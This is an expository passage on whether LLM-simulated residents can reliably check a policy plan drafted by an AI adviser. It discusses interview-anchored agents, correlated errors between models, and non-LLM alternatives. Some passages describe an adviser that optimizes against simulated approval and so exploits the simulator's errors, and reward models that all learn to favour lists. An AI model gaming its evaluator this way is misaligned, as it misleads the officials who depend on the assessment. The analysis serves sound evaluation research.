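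Testing fewer designs reduces the overstatement, but it also gives up real improvements. In the example, cutting the search from 100 designs to ten lowers both the overstatement and the winner's real lead from 8.9 to 5.4 points. Penalties that limit how far training moves a model involve a similar trade-off. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), a study of models that compete for audiences, cites a finding that such penalties reduce misbehaviour but make the model perform worse.

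It's also hard to know how strict the penalty should be. In the summary experiment, the smallest single reward model did best under a moderate penalty and the largest did best under the weakest one. The researchers could see this only because they had a separate judge. And if the adviser shares the simulator's errors from the start, the penalty won't remove them, because it only keeps the adviser close to its original behaviour.

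Averaging several simulators before choosing a winner helps much more if their errors are unrelated. With five independent simulators, the winner among the 100 designs is overstated by only 2.3 points and has a real lead of 11.4. If the five simulators' errors correlate at 0.8, the overstatement is still 7.8 points and the real lead is 9.2.

Eisenstein and colleagues' results follow this pattern. They compared ordinary summaries with summaries that reward models had chosen from 64 drafts, using the larger reward model as the judge. The chosen summaries won 85.3 per cent of the time when a single large reward model chose them, 87.3 per cent when the choice was based on the average of five models with the same pretraining, and 90.0 per cent when the five had different pretraining. When the reward models were used for training, though, even the more varied groups shared some weaknesses. About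 8 per cent of a helpful assistant's answers in the training data were lists, but after training about half were, because every reward model in the group had come to score lists more highly.

An uncertainty penalty goes further than averaging by subtracting points from plans on which the simulators disagree. But it could steer the search towards errors they all share, because a plan that every simulator overrates equally loses no points.

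In practice, the penalty has made little difference. Afrin and Shihab had five models score 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems. The answers came from a small model that was right only about 3 per cent of the time, and 44 of the problems had at least one right answer among the 32. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a right answer for 12 problems, and adding an uncertainty penalty raised that to 13. Eisenstein and colleagues found that subtracting the standard deviation raised the success rate by one percentage point with their smallest reward models and lowered it by half a point with their largest.

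The office could also correct the winning score downward. In the example, it would halve the winner's lead, because half of the variance in the scores is error. It can't learn that fraction from the simulators, but it could estimate it from earlier plans with both simulated and real results. The correction would then hold only for plans that the adviser produces in the same way as those earlier ones. If the adviser starts to revise its drafts in response to the simulated residents, errors will make up a larger share of the winning score than before.

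## Do agents built from interviews with real people break the circle?

An adviser that optimizes for simulated approval will exploit the simulator's errors about people. The office could reduce those errors by basing each simulated resident on a real one, which leaves the model fewer details to fill in. An anchored agent is a simulated person built from one real person's interview or survey answers.

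The most detailed test of this idea is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), in which Park, Zou and colleagues modeled agents on 1,052 American adults and compared each agent's answers with the real person's.

### From a two-hour interview to an agent

Park and colleagues recruited their participants from an online panel in the summer of 2024. An AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours, using a slightly shortened script from the American Voices Project, an earlier study of life in the United States. The script begins with the person's life story and moves on to family, work, health, money and politics. Because another team wrote it, the researchers couldn't tailor the interview to the tests that followed. After each reply, GPT-4o decided whether to ask a follow-up question or move on. Participants spoke about 6,500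 words on average.

They then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey and a 44-item personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money, and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

The agent is a prompt containing the whole transcript, up to four questions, and an instruction to answer exactly as this person would. The researchers first used GPT-4o and added notes it had written about each person from the viewpoint of several social sciences. In a 2026 revision, they switched to Claude Opus 5.5 and dropped the notes, which no longer helped. The results below are for Opus 5.5 unless another model is named.

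The researchers also built agents from different information to see what the interview added. One version had only a person's age, gender, race, ideology and party, and another had a short self-description. A third had the person's answers to other survey questions, and a fourth had both those answers and the interview. The researchers never gave an agent the answer it had to predict, and they dropped 27 survey questions that nearly repeated an interview question.

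### What does "85 per cent as accurate" mean?

The first version of the study became known for the finding that its agents were 85 per cent as accurate as the participants themselves. People don't always repeat their own answers, so Park and colleagues divided each agent's accuracy by the person's consistency over two weeks:

normalized accuracy = agent's accuracy / person's own consistency

Suppose a woman answers 150 questions and gives the same answer to 120 of them two weeks later, which makes her 80 per cent consistent. Her agent matches 102 of her original answers, or 68 per cent. Its normalized accuracy is 0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85, but it gets 48 of the 150 wrong, nearly a third.

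Without the 27 overlapping questions, the figure for interview agents is 83 per cent with GPT-4o and 88 per cent with Opus 5.5. Both figures sound better than they are, because someone who knew nothing about the individuals and always picked the sample's most common answer would score 75 per cent on the same scale. That person would be right 59.3 per cent of the time, and dividing this by the participants' average consistency of 79.5 per cent gives 75 per cent.

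A fairer measure is how far an agent gets from that baseline towards the participants' own consistency. Interview agents were right 69.4 per cent of the time, so they covered

(69.4 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 50 per cent

of the distance. Agents with only demographic facts covered 5 per cent, and agents with both the interview and the survey answers covered 67 per cent.

An agent can also predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. A man who would say yes on four days out of five repeats his answer only 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while an agent that always answers yes for him is right 80 per cent of the time. An agent with a normalized accuracy of 100 per cent could therefore still be some way from perfect. The revised paper reports raw accuracy and consistency in its main text and moves the ratio of the two to a supplementary table.

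### Where the interview helps

The value of an interview depends heavily on the task:

| What the agent was built from | Survey answers right | Personality: correlation with the person | Economic games: average error (0 to 1) | Experiments: typical overstatement of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 | 8.2 times |
| Short self-description | 59.7% | 0.75 | 0.27 | 5.8 times |
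| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 | 5.2 times |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.29 | 5.5 times |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 | 4.9 times |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 | – |

A short self-description predicted survey answers no better than demographic facts did. The full interview raised accuracy by nine percentage points with both GPT-4o and Opus 5.5. It also reduced errors in the proportions that a poll depends on. When agents were given both the interview and survey answers, the spread of their answers rose from 70 to 87 per cent of the human spread, and the average correlation between attitudes and ideology fell from 0.57 to 0.38, compared with 0.26 in real people. A simulated city built this way should contain more drivers who support the charge, though still too few.

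In the economic games, the interview made no difference. The agents did no better than predicting the average choice for everybody, which gives an error of 0.28. They leaned towards the choice that earns the most money, whatever the interview revealed about the person.

The games matter to the transport office because one of them, the public goods game, resembles the congestion charge. Each of four players has $4 and chooses how much to put into a common pot. The organisers double the pot and share it equally, so a player who puts in a dollar gets back only 50 cents, but the group as a whole gains. Similarly, a driver who leaves the car at home is inconvenienced, while everyone else gets an emptier road. The correlation between the interview agents' contributions and their participants' was only 0.10, compared with 0.46 between the participants' own contributions two weeks apart.

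Anchored agents also overreact to interventions. In one experiment, participants read about a nursing-home employee who had switched patients' medicines, either on purpose or by mistake, and could then choose a task that involved assigning blame. Whether the switch was deliberate made twice as much difference among agents with both interviews and survey answers as among people, and six times as much among agents with only demographic facts. Across the five experiments, the order of the effects from small to large was about right (a correlation of 0.92), but five experiments are too few to rely on.

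Agents given real participants' profiles also overreacted in Doudkin and colleagues' persuasion test. The office should therefore expect anchored agents to exaggerate how much the discount for low earners would increase support, though less than agents with thinner descriptions would.

### Survey answers as an anchor

Interviews are expensive, and many countries already have surveys with hundreds of answers from each respondent. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) built agents from one of these, a European survey of people over 50. They gave a model about 175 answers from each person in France, Germany and Spain and asked it to predict that person's attitudes to saving for retirement. For comparison, they built agents of the same people from seven demographic facts.

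The demographic agents' opinions clustered around the average, and on financial literacy questions they gave too many correct answers and too few "don't know" replies. The agents with 175 answers came closer to real people on both opinions and financial literacy, but they still gave too few extreme answers and too many correct ones.

Garzón and colleagues then tried to reproduce an older American finding about how attitude to risk, financial knowledge and thinking about the future combine to predict retirement savings. Each factor predicted savings in both kinds of agent. The factors influenced each other's effects only in the survey-anchored agents, and some of these interactions had the wrong size or direction. The study supports Park and colleagues' conclusions, but it isn't fully independent because the two papers share two authors.

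Agents could also mislead the transport office by being better informed than real residents. Some real residents will think that the charge applies at weekends or will never hear about the discount. If the simulated residents have the plan in their prompts and interpret it perfectly, the office won't learn about these problems from the simulation.

Other researchers call agents of this kind "digital twins". According to Garzón and colleagues, Twin-2K-500, a study by Toubia and colleagues, built twins of 2,058 Americans from their answers to 500 questions and found that this much detail can bring simulated answers closer to real ones. *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*, a later study by Peng and colleagues, reported five systematic distortions, including answers that were too rational and too close to stereotypes. Park and colleagues looked for these distortions in their own agents. They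 found that thin descriptions produced the stereotyping and that interviews combined with survey answers reversed it, but agents built either way were still too rational.

### What the model still has to supply

An interview replaces some of the model's assumptions about a person with facts, but the model still has to predict how that person would react. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) presents this as a strength, since the agent can draw on "all of the psychological and social science expertise" embedded in the model. It is also a problem for the office, because an adviser from the same lineage has learned the same expertise, including any errors in it.

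Park and colleagues used Opus 5.5 to check how often 200 participants' interview transcripts contained the answers to the survey questions. Participants had stated the answer to about 10 per cent of questions, and stated or implied it for 41 per cent. Coverage was 70 per cent for facts and behaviour and 26 per cent for political attitudes and votes. Some implied answers were almost certain, such as that a man who had been on disability benefit for 17 years had no supervisor at work. Others were much less certain, such as a person's view on the death penalty, which had to be inferred from their statement that they were very liberal.

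Opus 5.5 also played the agents, so these figures reflect Opus's judgment of what a transcript implies. If Opus is wrong about how liberals feel about a policy, it could classify a wrong answer as implied by the transcript and then give the same answer when playing the agent.

Even so, the interviews moved the agents' answers away from the model's defaults. Park and colleagues compared the agents with a generic simulation that had no information about anyone. Agents given only demographic facts matched the generic simulation 75 per cent of the time and the real person 61 per cent of the time. Agents given both the interview and survey answers matched the generic simulation 64 per cent of the time and the real person 73 per cent of the time. If an adviser's picture of residents' views resembles the generic simulation, agents anchored to real people's answers should repeat fewer of the adviser's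 mistakes, at least on questions like these.

For most of these questions, however, the prompt included closely related ones. In the first analysis, with GPT-4o and 100 participants, agents built from survey answers were right 64 per cent of the time. When the researchers withheld the whole block of questions around the one they wanted to predict, accuracy fell to 60 per cent. A new congestion charge may differ more from anything in the transcript than one survey block does from another. *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists inaccuracy in unfamiliar contexts among the main problems for such simulations. It also warns about results that look accurate but come from a process unlike human thinking, which makes it hard to know when they will stop being accurate.

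The distinction between facts and reactions also shows how far an interview can make a simulator's errors independent of the adviser's. Suppose the adviser's error about support for a plan is F + S, where F comes from wrong assumptions about residents' circumstances and S from wrong assumptions about how people in those circumstances react. F and S are uncorrelated, with variances of 60 and 40, so the adviser is typically off by 10 points. A simulator that runs on the same model with thin descriptions of residents makes both errors, and its errors correlate with the adviser's at r = 1.

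Now give the simulator perfect interviews, which remove F completely. Its typical error falls to 6.3 points, but what remains is all shared with the adviser:

r = Cov(F + S, S) / √(100 × 40) = 40 / 63.2 = 0.63

Real interviews have gaps, which the model fills with its own assumptions. If half of each factual error remains, the simulator is typically off by 7.4 points and r is 0.94. The office's simulator would be clearly more accurate but hardly more independent.

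These figures are invented, and no published study seems to have measured how strongly the errors of anchored agents correlate with those of an adviser. Park and colleagues' data give some indication of how much the model contributes. When they replaced GPT-4o with Opus 5.5 and simplified the prompt, the interview agents' accuracy rose by almost four points, with no new information about the people interviewed.

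### Which answers about the congestion charge would an interview settle?

Suppose the office interviews a woman who delivers parcels in her own van, using a script that covers work, money and politics but not road charges:

| Question | What the interview can supply | What the model has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Does she drive into the centre on weekdays? | The answer | Nothing |
| Could she afford the fee every day? | Her income, bills and savings | A simple inference |
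| Would she trust the council to spend the money on buses? | Her political views | A guess based on related opinions |
| Would she support the flat fee? | Her circumstances | How she would weigh the cost against emptier roads |
| Would a discount change her mind? | Her income | Whether she would apply, and how much it would matter to her |
| Would she raise her prices, change her hours or stop coming? | Her working hours and customers | How she would behave once she had to pay |

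The American Voices Project script would settle the first two questions fairly well, because it includes questions about how predictable and flexible people's working hours are and how they would pay for a $400 emergency. An agent built from these answers would no longer be a stereotype of a van driver, and the office would learn which residents face the fee and which can't afford it.

Further down the table, the interview constrains the answer less. Suppose the adviser recommended the flat fee partly because it assumed drivers would avoid paying by delivering before the charging hours begin. The woman told the interviewer she chooses her own hours. An agent that runs on the same model as the adviser may conclude that she would start earlier and wouldn't mind the fee. But the shops she delivers to don't open until nine, which never came up in the interview. The adviser and the agent would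 then have made the same mistake, and her real remark about her hours would make the agent's reason sound more convincing.

The office could write its own interview script and ask about opening times, bus routes and past fares. This would move some questions up the table. But the script would cover only what the planners had thought of, and the adviser keeps changing the plan. By the fifth draft, the charge might include a permit for trades or a monthly cap, and residents' reactions to those would again come from the model. As the adviser keeps searching, its plans may move further from anything the residents talked about.

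### How long does an interview stay true?

People's circumstances and opinions change, so an agent can express views that the person it was built from no longer holds. Park and colleagues' data show a small drop in accuracy within two weeks. The interview agents' accuracy was 69.4 per cent against participants' first set of answers and 68.5 per cent against their second. The accuracy of agents built from survey answers fell further, from 69.3 to 67.7 per cent, perhaps because participants had given those survey answers on the same occasion, and in the same mood, as the first set the agents had to predict.

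Over longer periods, the best evidence comes from a Dutch panel that questions the same people year after year. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built agents from answers given before 2023 and tested them on the same people's later answers, using 500 people for each of two tasks. In one task, the most accurate agents received a summary of the person's earlier answers and the individual answers most relevant to each new question. They were right 53.6 per cent of the time, compared with 51.5 per cent when the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, had only background facts such as age and income.

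A gain of two points is small compared with the nine points that Park and colleagues' interviews added. We can't attribute the whole difference to the age of the earlier answers, because those answers also came from surveys on other topics, and Jia and colleagues didn't test fresh answers for comparison. They also favoured people with the most recorded answers, which should have made the task easier.

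The agents did best on questions that most people answer the same way and for people whose answers followed a common pattern, and worst for people with unusual answers. When Jia and colleagues sorted the real respondents and the agents separately into groups with similar answers, the two sets of groups had almost nothing in common for 11 of the 12 versions they tried. An office using these agents would probably not find a small group with an unexpected objection.

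Interviewing people again could keep the agents up to date, and it may cost less than it seems. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80 per cent of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent, so about 24 minutes of conversation gave three-quarters of the gain from the full interview. Turning the transcripts into bullet points, which removed the participants' own way of speaking, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. An office could therefore hold shorter interviews and repeat them more often, though it would still have to notice when an event such as a rise in fuel prices had made the old interviews out of date.

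### Who agrees to the interview?

Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* describes the 1,052 participants as representative of the American population, but the revised paper calls them a nonprobability quota sample. The researchers chose from people who had volunteered for a panel and tried to match the population on several traits. They missed some of their targets. Only 2.3 per cent of the participants hadn't finished high school, compared with a target of 10.6 per cent, and there were too few Southerners and too many Democrats. More than a quarter of those who completed the first round didn't complete the second.

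A researcher can correct the proportions with weights, but the 2.3 per cent is only 24 people, so each of their agents would have to count as more than four agents. Weights also can't correct for differences between people who will talk to an AI for two hours and people of the same age and education who won't. In the city, van drivers paid by the parcel are among the least likely to have two hours to spare. The agents would then be based on the few drivers who did, and the simulator would still represent the rest using assumptions it shares with the adviser.

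Richer information made the agents more evenly accurate across most of the groups that took part. The gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted levels of education was 6.9 points when agents had only demographic facts, but 2.7 points when they had interviews and survey answers. The smaller gap was also below the gap in the participants' own consistency. Agents built from interviews can therefore predict an under-represented group fairly well once its members agree to take part.

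### What did they agree to?

A two-hour account of someone's life is hard to make anonymous. Park and colleagues replaced names with pseudonyms but warned participants that complete anonymity was difficult and that later models might infer more about them than current ones can. The researchers also explained that they would model how each person might behave. For 25 years after the study, participants can ask to have their data removed, and the consent terms allow only academic use.

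Three of the authors co-founded Simile, and a fourth owns a share of it. According to the paper, the study's design, data collection and first analyses predate the company, and nobody has used the interviews or the agents commercially.

A city would need a different agreement, because it would use the agents to make decisions about the people they represent. Someone may be happy to describe their working life to a researcher and still object when a simulated version of them approves a charge they have never heard of. The city could ask permission for each new use, publish only totals, and delete an agent when the person it represents withdraws. If opponents of the charge withdraw at a higher rate than supporters, simulated support will rise even though nobody has changed their mind.

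Once the adviser has settled on a final plan, the office could also send it, with one question, to the residents whose interviews were used to build the agents. Their replies would show how far off the agents were on this charge, which no interview recorded beforehand can show.

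## What would make a simulator independent of the adviser?

Interviews can give simulated residents real incomes and working hours, but a language model still generates their reactions to a plan. If that model and the adviser learned how people react from the same text, the office needs a simulator that draws on a different source. It has six options, ordered from the most overlap with the adviser to the least: reword the prompt, change the random seed, switch to another company's model, fine-tune a model on records of what people did, use a model pretrained on separate text, or do without a language model.

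### Changing the prompt or the seed

Rewording the prompt doesn't change the model or its training text. It can show that a result depends on the wording, which the office should know before it tells the council about "61 per cent support". But if the model underestimates how much van drivers mind paying, it will probably do so under most wordings, as Scarinci and colleagues' test of reworded prompts suggests.

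*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested two more ambitious prompts on its simulated Lithuanian employees. One told the models to avoid typical biases, and the other included complete sets of answers from real employees as examples. Neither closed the gap between simulated and real respondents.

Changing the random seed when a finished model answers questions only changes which answers it samples. A new seed for pretraining makes more difference, as Eisenstein and colleagues found with reward models, but the model still learns from the same text, and hardly any city could afford to pretrain a model again.

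### Another company's model

Building the simulator on a different company's model changes the model, the human feedback used to train it and some of the training text. But both models were probably trained on much of the public web, and measured error correlations are often only slightly lower between models from different companies than between models from the same company. Two policy simulations from 2026 deliberately mixed model families.

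Sela (2026), in *Preserving Disagreement*, ran 120 simulated deliberations about child welfare and urban housing. In each, three agents argued for different policies over three rounds. Seven other agents read the debate and ranked the policies, each according to an assigned value such as security or simplicity. When one model played every part, the evaluators tended to pick the same policy regardless of their assigned values. Sela then gave each evaluator a different small model. A measure of how concentrated their first choices were fell from 70.9 to 46.1 per cent for child welfare, and from 46.0 to 22.9 per cent for housing.

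So mixing families can break up an artificial consensus. Sela compared the two arrangements only with each other, not with a human panel, so the comparison doesn't show whether the new disagreements resemble those among real people. Some of the variety also came from the design. Sela assigned each model to the viewpoint whose typical vocabulary it used most, and some models then didn't represent their viewpoint well. Of the three evaluators instructed to judge by security, the one running on Google's Gemma 2 did so, while the one running on Qwen2.5-Coder often drifted into arguments about performance. Such drift adds disagreement without providing evidence about people who care about security.

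In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) compared how much AI agents' influence varied across model families and within one. In each of almost 6,000 deliberations, five agents, each representing a simulated person, divided a budget among four priorities for AI policy. The agents ran on models from five companies. The researchers measured each agent's influence by how close the final budget came to the one its person wanted, on a scale from 0 to 100. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those running on Mistral Large had the least. When the researchers repeated the experiment with five versions of Google's Gemini, influence varied by only 1.28 points, substantially less than among the five companies' models.

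This supports treating a model's family as a real difference. But a model's influence over a group budget doesn't show how accurately it represents people. Gemini 3.6 Flash also played the simulated people and wrote the final budget in both experiments, so the mixed version varied only the agents between those two steps. An office that copied this design would get its residents' wishes from a single model, even if the agents debating them came from several companies.

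Another part of the study suggests that those wishes were fairly similar. In 1,000 deliberations about rules for groups of AI agents, 90 per cent of the simulated people found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy, but 69 per cent also found it in a policy another group had written. More than 90 per cent of the policies required human approval for some kind of action. Real people might agree on that too, but a later experiment with 746 of them didn't test it, because they divided budgets and rated their satisfaction with the process.

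### New data for a language model

A developer can fine-tune an existing model on behavioural data, such as journeys, purchases or votes, as Huang and colleagues did for PolicySim. Where the data cover a question, they can correct what the model learned from web text. On other questions, the model still relies on its pretraining. A simulator fine-tuned on ten years of parking payments might accurately predict how drivers would respond to higher parking prices, but still base its answer about a road charge on newspaper columns that were also in the adviser's training data.

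Behavioural records also have gaps. Someone who stopped driving into the centre because of the parking fees no longer appears in the payment data, so the simulator learns mostly from people who kept paying.

Pretraining the simulator on separate text would make it still more independent of the adviser. A developer could train it only on material that was kept out of the adviser's training, such as transcripts of council hearings, recordings of local phone-ins and newspapers that aren't online. The two models could not then learn the same false claim from the same web page.

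The simulator and the adviser could still share a blind spot because their training data comes from the same society. If van drivers rarely speak at council hearings or write online, both collections leave them out. Both models may also make the same mistake because they learn in the same way, like the two straight-line simulators in Bastani and colleagues' example. The separate collection would be far smaller than the web, so the simulator would probably be less accurate overall. Nobody seems to have published a test of a simulated public built this way.

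### Simulators that use no language model

Governments simulated the effects of policies long before language models existed. One established method is tax-benefit microsimulation, which applies tax and benefit rules to survey records of real households and adds up the results. For the congestion charge, the office could take a travel survey and calculate the share of income that each household would pay:

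burdenᵢ = f × dᵢ / yᵢ

Here f is the daily fee, dᵢ is the number of days a year that household i drives into the centre, and yᵢ is its yearly income. With survey weights, the program can estimate how many low earners would pay more than, say, 2 per cent of their income, without using any text about what drivers are like.

The calculation assumes that everyone keeps driving as before. To drop that assumption, an analyst has to add an estimate of how much less people drive when the price rises. That estimate usually comes from studies of earlier charges, and the adviser may have learned from the same studies. Microsimulation also can't show whether residents would support the plan, because a household that loses money might still welcome the cleaner air.

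In a rule-based agent model, simulated travellers follow rules written by a person, such as "take the bus if it is cheaper and no more than ten minutes slower". These models can show feedback that a household-by-household calculation misses. For example, when some drivers switch to the bus, traffic moves faster and a few of them switch back. But the modeller has to think of every rule that matters. The rules often come from textbooks that are also in the adviser's training data, and if the modeller asks a language model to write them, the simulator and the adviser again draw on the same training data.

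Statistical models of survey data come closest to a simulated public, because they can produce artificial respondents with opinions. One of them, the Gaussian copula, describes how often people give each answer to each question and how their answers to different questions go together. To create a respondent, a program draws a set of numbers z₁, z₂, … from a normal distribution with the right correlations between them. It then converts each number into an answer:

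answer to question j = Fⱼ⁻¹(Φ(zⱼ))

Φ turns zⱼ into a percentile, and Fⱼ⁻¹ gives the answer at that percentile among real people's answers to question j. If 15 per cent of real people strongly agree with a statement, a respondent at the 90th percentile strongly agrees.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had 37 language models imitate 100 employees, and fitted a copula to other employees' answers. On a combined measure of realism, the best language model scored 0.81, the copula scored 0.82, and the 100 employees' real answers scored 0.89. A regression trained on the language models' simulated respondents predicted real employees worse than guessing the average.

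On this survey, a copula fitted to completed questionnaires did as well as the best language model, though it had some advantage because it used real answers to the same 68 questions. It can't predict answers to a question that nobody has been asked, such as one about a new congestion charge. The office could fit a copula to surveys about charges in other cities, but it would then have to assume that its own residents think like the people in those cities.

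*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) fits its copula, a simple statistical model, to the same respondents it is tested on, so the copula's result is a reference point for language models, not a competitor. A statistical model can also be too simple. Bang and colleagues drew answers at random from the published proportions for each party, without linking one question to another. The resulting opinions on unrelated issues were only about half as correlated as real people's, and this method did worse than their language-model personas on every survey.

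*LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh, 2026) compared the two approaches on behaviour instead of opinions, using each to predict how much people in the United Arab Emirates visited six kinds of place during the COVID-19 pandemic. One approach used ten personas running on Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, with a correction learned from a year of real movement data. The other was gradient boosting, a statistical method that combines many small decision trees.

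| Typical error, in percentage points | Personas | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|
| Workplaces | 7.6 | 70.5 |
| Shops and recreation | 14.4 | 23.2 |
| Parks | 18.9 | 28.1 |
| Groceries and pharmacies | 45.7 | 28.3 |
| Public transport stations | 52.6 | 38.7 |
| Homes | 15.4 | 6.1 |
| Average of all six | 25.8 | 32.5 |
| Average without workplaces | 29.4 | 24.9 |

Koaik and colleagues report the 21 per cent improvement in the overall average, but all of it comes from the workplace category. The statistical model's error there was 70 points, which suggests that something went wrong with it, and it did better on the other five categories taken together. The real data mattered far more than the choice between the two methods. Without the correction, the personas' average error was 78.3. The language model was released years after the pandemic, so its training text may have described the behaviour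 it was predicting.

An office doesn't have to choose a single method. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, scored combinations of measures against harms from AI with

F = αM − βC + γD.

M is a language model's estimate of how much harm the measures would prevent, C is a cost set by a panel of experts, and D is how strongly ordinary people want the measures. The user chooses the weights α, β and γ. Political manipulation alone had 31 possible measures, which can be combined in 2³¹ (about two billion) ways. The researchers explored these combinations with a search algorithm.

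An error in the language model can enter this score only through M. A search that long would find such errors, but C and D, which come from people, limit how much those errors can affect the result. With equal weights, the search chose only a few cheap and popular measures. When M counted for more, it chose many, partly because cost then counted for less. A city could score its designs similarly, combining simulated approval, a microsimulated burden on low earners, and residents' own ratings of each feature.

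### How accurate does an independent simulator have to be?

A simulator without a language model may well be less accurate than one from the adviser's own family. Suppose the adviser is right 80 per cent of the time and the office can afford one of two simulators. The related one is right 85 per cent of the time, and its errors correlate with the adviser's at 0.8. The unrelated one is right only 70 per cent of the time, but its errors are independent of the adviser's. As before, the office starts with a probability of 0.5 that a majority supports the plan, and each accuracy is the same whether a majority supports or opposes it.

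For the related simulator, Kaniovski's formula gives:

- both right: 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.8 × √(0.80 × 0.20 × 0.85 × 0.15) = 0.680 + 0.114 = 0.794
- both wrong: 0.20 × 0.15 + 0.114 = 0.144
- chance that an agreed answer is right: 0.794 / (0.794 + 0.144) = 0.85

For the unrelated one, the correlation term is zero:

- both right: 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56
- both wrong: 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06
- chance that an agreed answer is right: 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.06) = 0.90

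Agreement from the simulator unrelated to the adviser is better evidence, even though that simulator is less accurate. An unrelated simulator would need to be right only 58 per cent of the time for its agreement to be as strong evidence as the related simulator's.

That doesn't settle which simulator to buy, because the office also has to decide what to do when the models disagree:

| | Related, 85% accurate | Unrelated, 70% accurate |
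|---|---|---|
| How often it agrees with the adviser | 94% | 62% |
| Chance that an agreed answer is right | 85% | 90% |
| When they disagree, chance that the adviser is right | 9% | 63% |
| Questions on which both are wrong | 14% | 6% |

If the office has only the models to go on, it should buy the related simulator and always follow it. The office would then be right on 85 per cent of questions. The unrelated simulator would never change a decision, because when it and the adviser disagree, the adviser is more likely to be right. The office would therefore stay at 80 per cent.

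The unrelated simulator is more useful if the office can survey real residents on questions where the adviser and simulator disagree. If the residents' answers settle those questions, the office is wrong only where both models agree on a wrong answer, which happens on 6 per cent of questions with the unrelated simulator and 14 per cent with the related one. The office has to survey residents on 38 per cent of questions with the unrelated simulator, compared with 6 per cent with the related one, but the extra surveys explain only part of the lower error rate. If it used the related simulator and surveyed residents on as many questions, choosing the additional ones at random, it would still be wrong on about 10 per cent.

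All of this depends on the weaker simulator's errors being nearly independent of the adviser's. If the two sets of errors correlate at more than about 0.28, the weaker simulator's agreement with the adviser is weaker evidence than the related simulator's. Researchers have measured average correlations of roughly 0.34 to 0.65 between models from different companies, so a weaker language model from another supplier would usually exceed that limit, though a statistical model might not.

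### Separate teams, similar mistakes

Having different people build a simulator doesn't necessarily make it independent of the adviser. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and a computer acts on the majority's output. Software engineers assumed that having separate teams made the programs independent. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported a careful test of that assumption.

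Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other but let them use any reference books. After passing 200 trial cases, every program ran on the same million test cases.

Six of the programs never failed, and the rest were right more than 99 per cent of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs should have failed together on about 127 of the million cases, given their individual failure rates. They did so on 1,255, and in two cases eight programs failed at once. Drawing the programs from two universities didn't help, because every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both.

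About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but gives wrong results at limited precision. Others checked only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. The students had misunderstood the same difficult parts of geometry and numerical analysis, and Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification had caused these faults. An adviser and a simulator might likewise both misjudge van drivers, even if the two systems had no direct link.

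Knight and Leveson stressed that they had tested only one application, and that N-version programming could still work, though less well than the theory of independent failures predicted. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson objected in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed it.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI instead of students. It used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the trial cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million test cases, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

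The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is much too large if the points lie almost in a line. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same cases in 65 per cent of pairs made with the same tool and 55 per cent of pairs made with different tools. Of the five tools, only OpenAI's Codex produced no program that failed after passing the trial. Changing the tool could therefore remove the shared mistake, but only if the new tool was Codex.

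Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 in the million cases for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Ron and colleagues regard this as strong evidence for the method, but a large part of the gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 cases. For the transport office, this suggests that a panel of simulators will protect it much better from one unusually bad model than from a misunderstanding that several models share.

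Climate research centres have borrowed and adapted each other's code for the atmosphere, the oceans and the land, so models with different names can share a common origin. Reto Knutti and colleagues sorted models by how similar their simulated climates were, and those with shared code tended to group together. If ten related models predict that a region will become drier, that is weaker evidence than the same prediction from ten independent models. But climate scientists can often trace where a model's code came from and give closely related models less weight. They can also check a model's output against decades of measurements. A city that buys two commercial language models can't trace their origins in the same way.

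### How could the office test for independence?

The office can directly measure how correlated the two models' errors are, as Kohli did for model judges, by testing both on cases where it already knows how people responded. The best cases are similar to the congestion charge, such as parking fees, bus fares and road closures, and local votes on any of them. The office has to record the adviser's predictions before giving it the simulator's.

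Famous cases are of little use for testing independence. The adviser and the simulator have probably both learned how people in London and Stockholm reacted to their congestion charges, so both will be right, and their success won't show how they would do on a charge that nobody has written about. Unpublished council surveys and events that happened after both models were trained are more informative.

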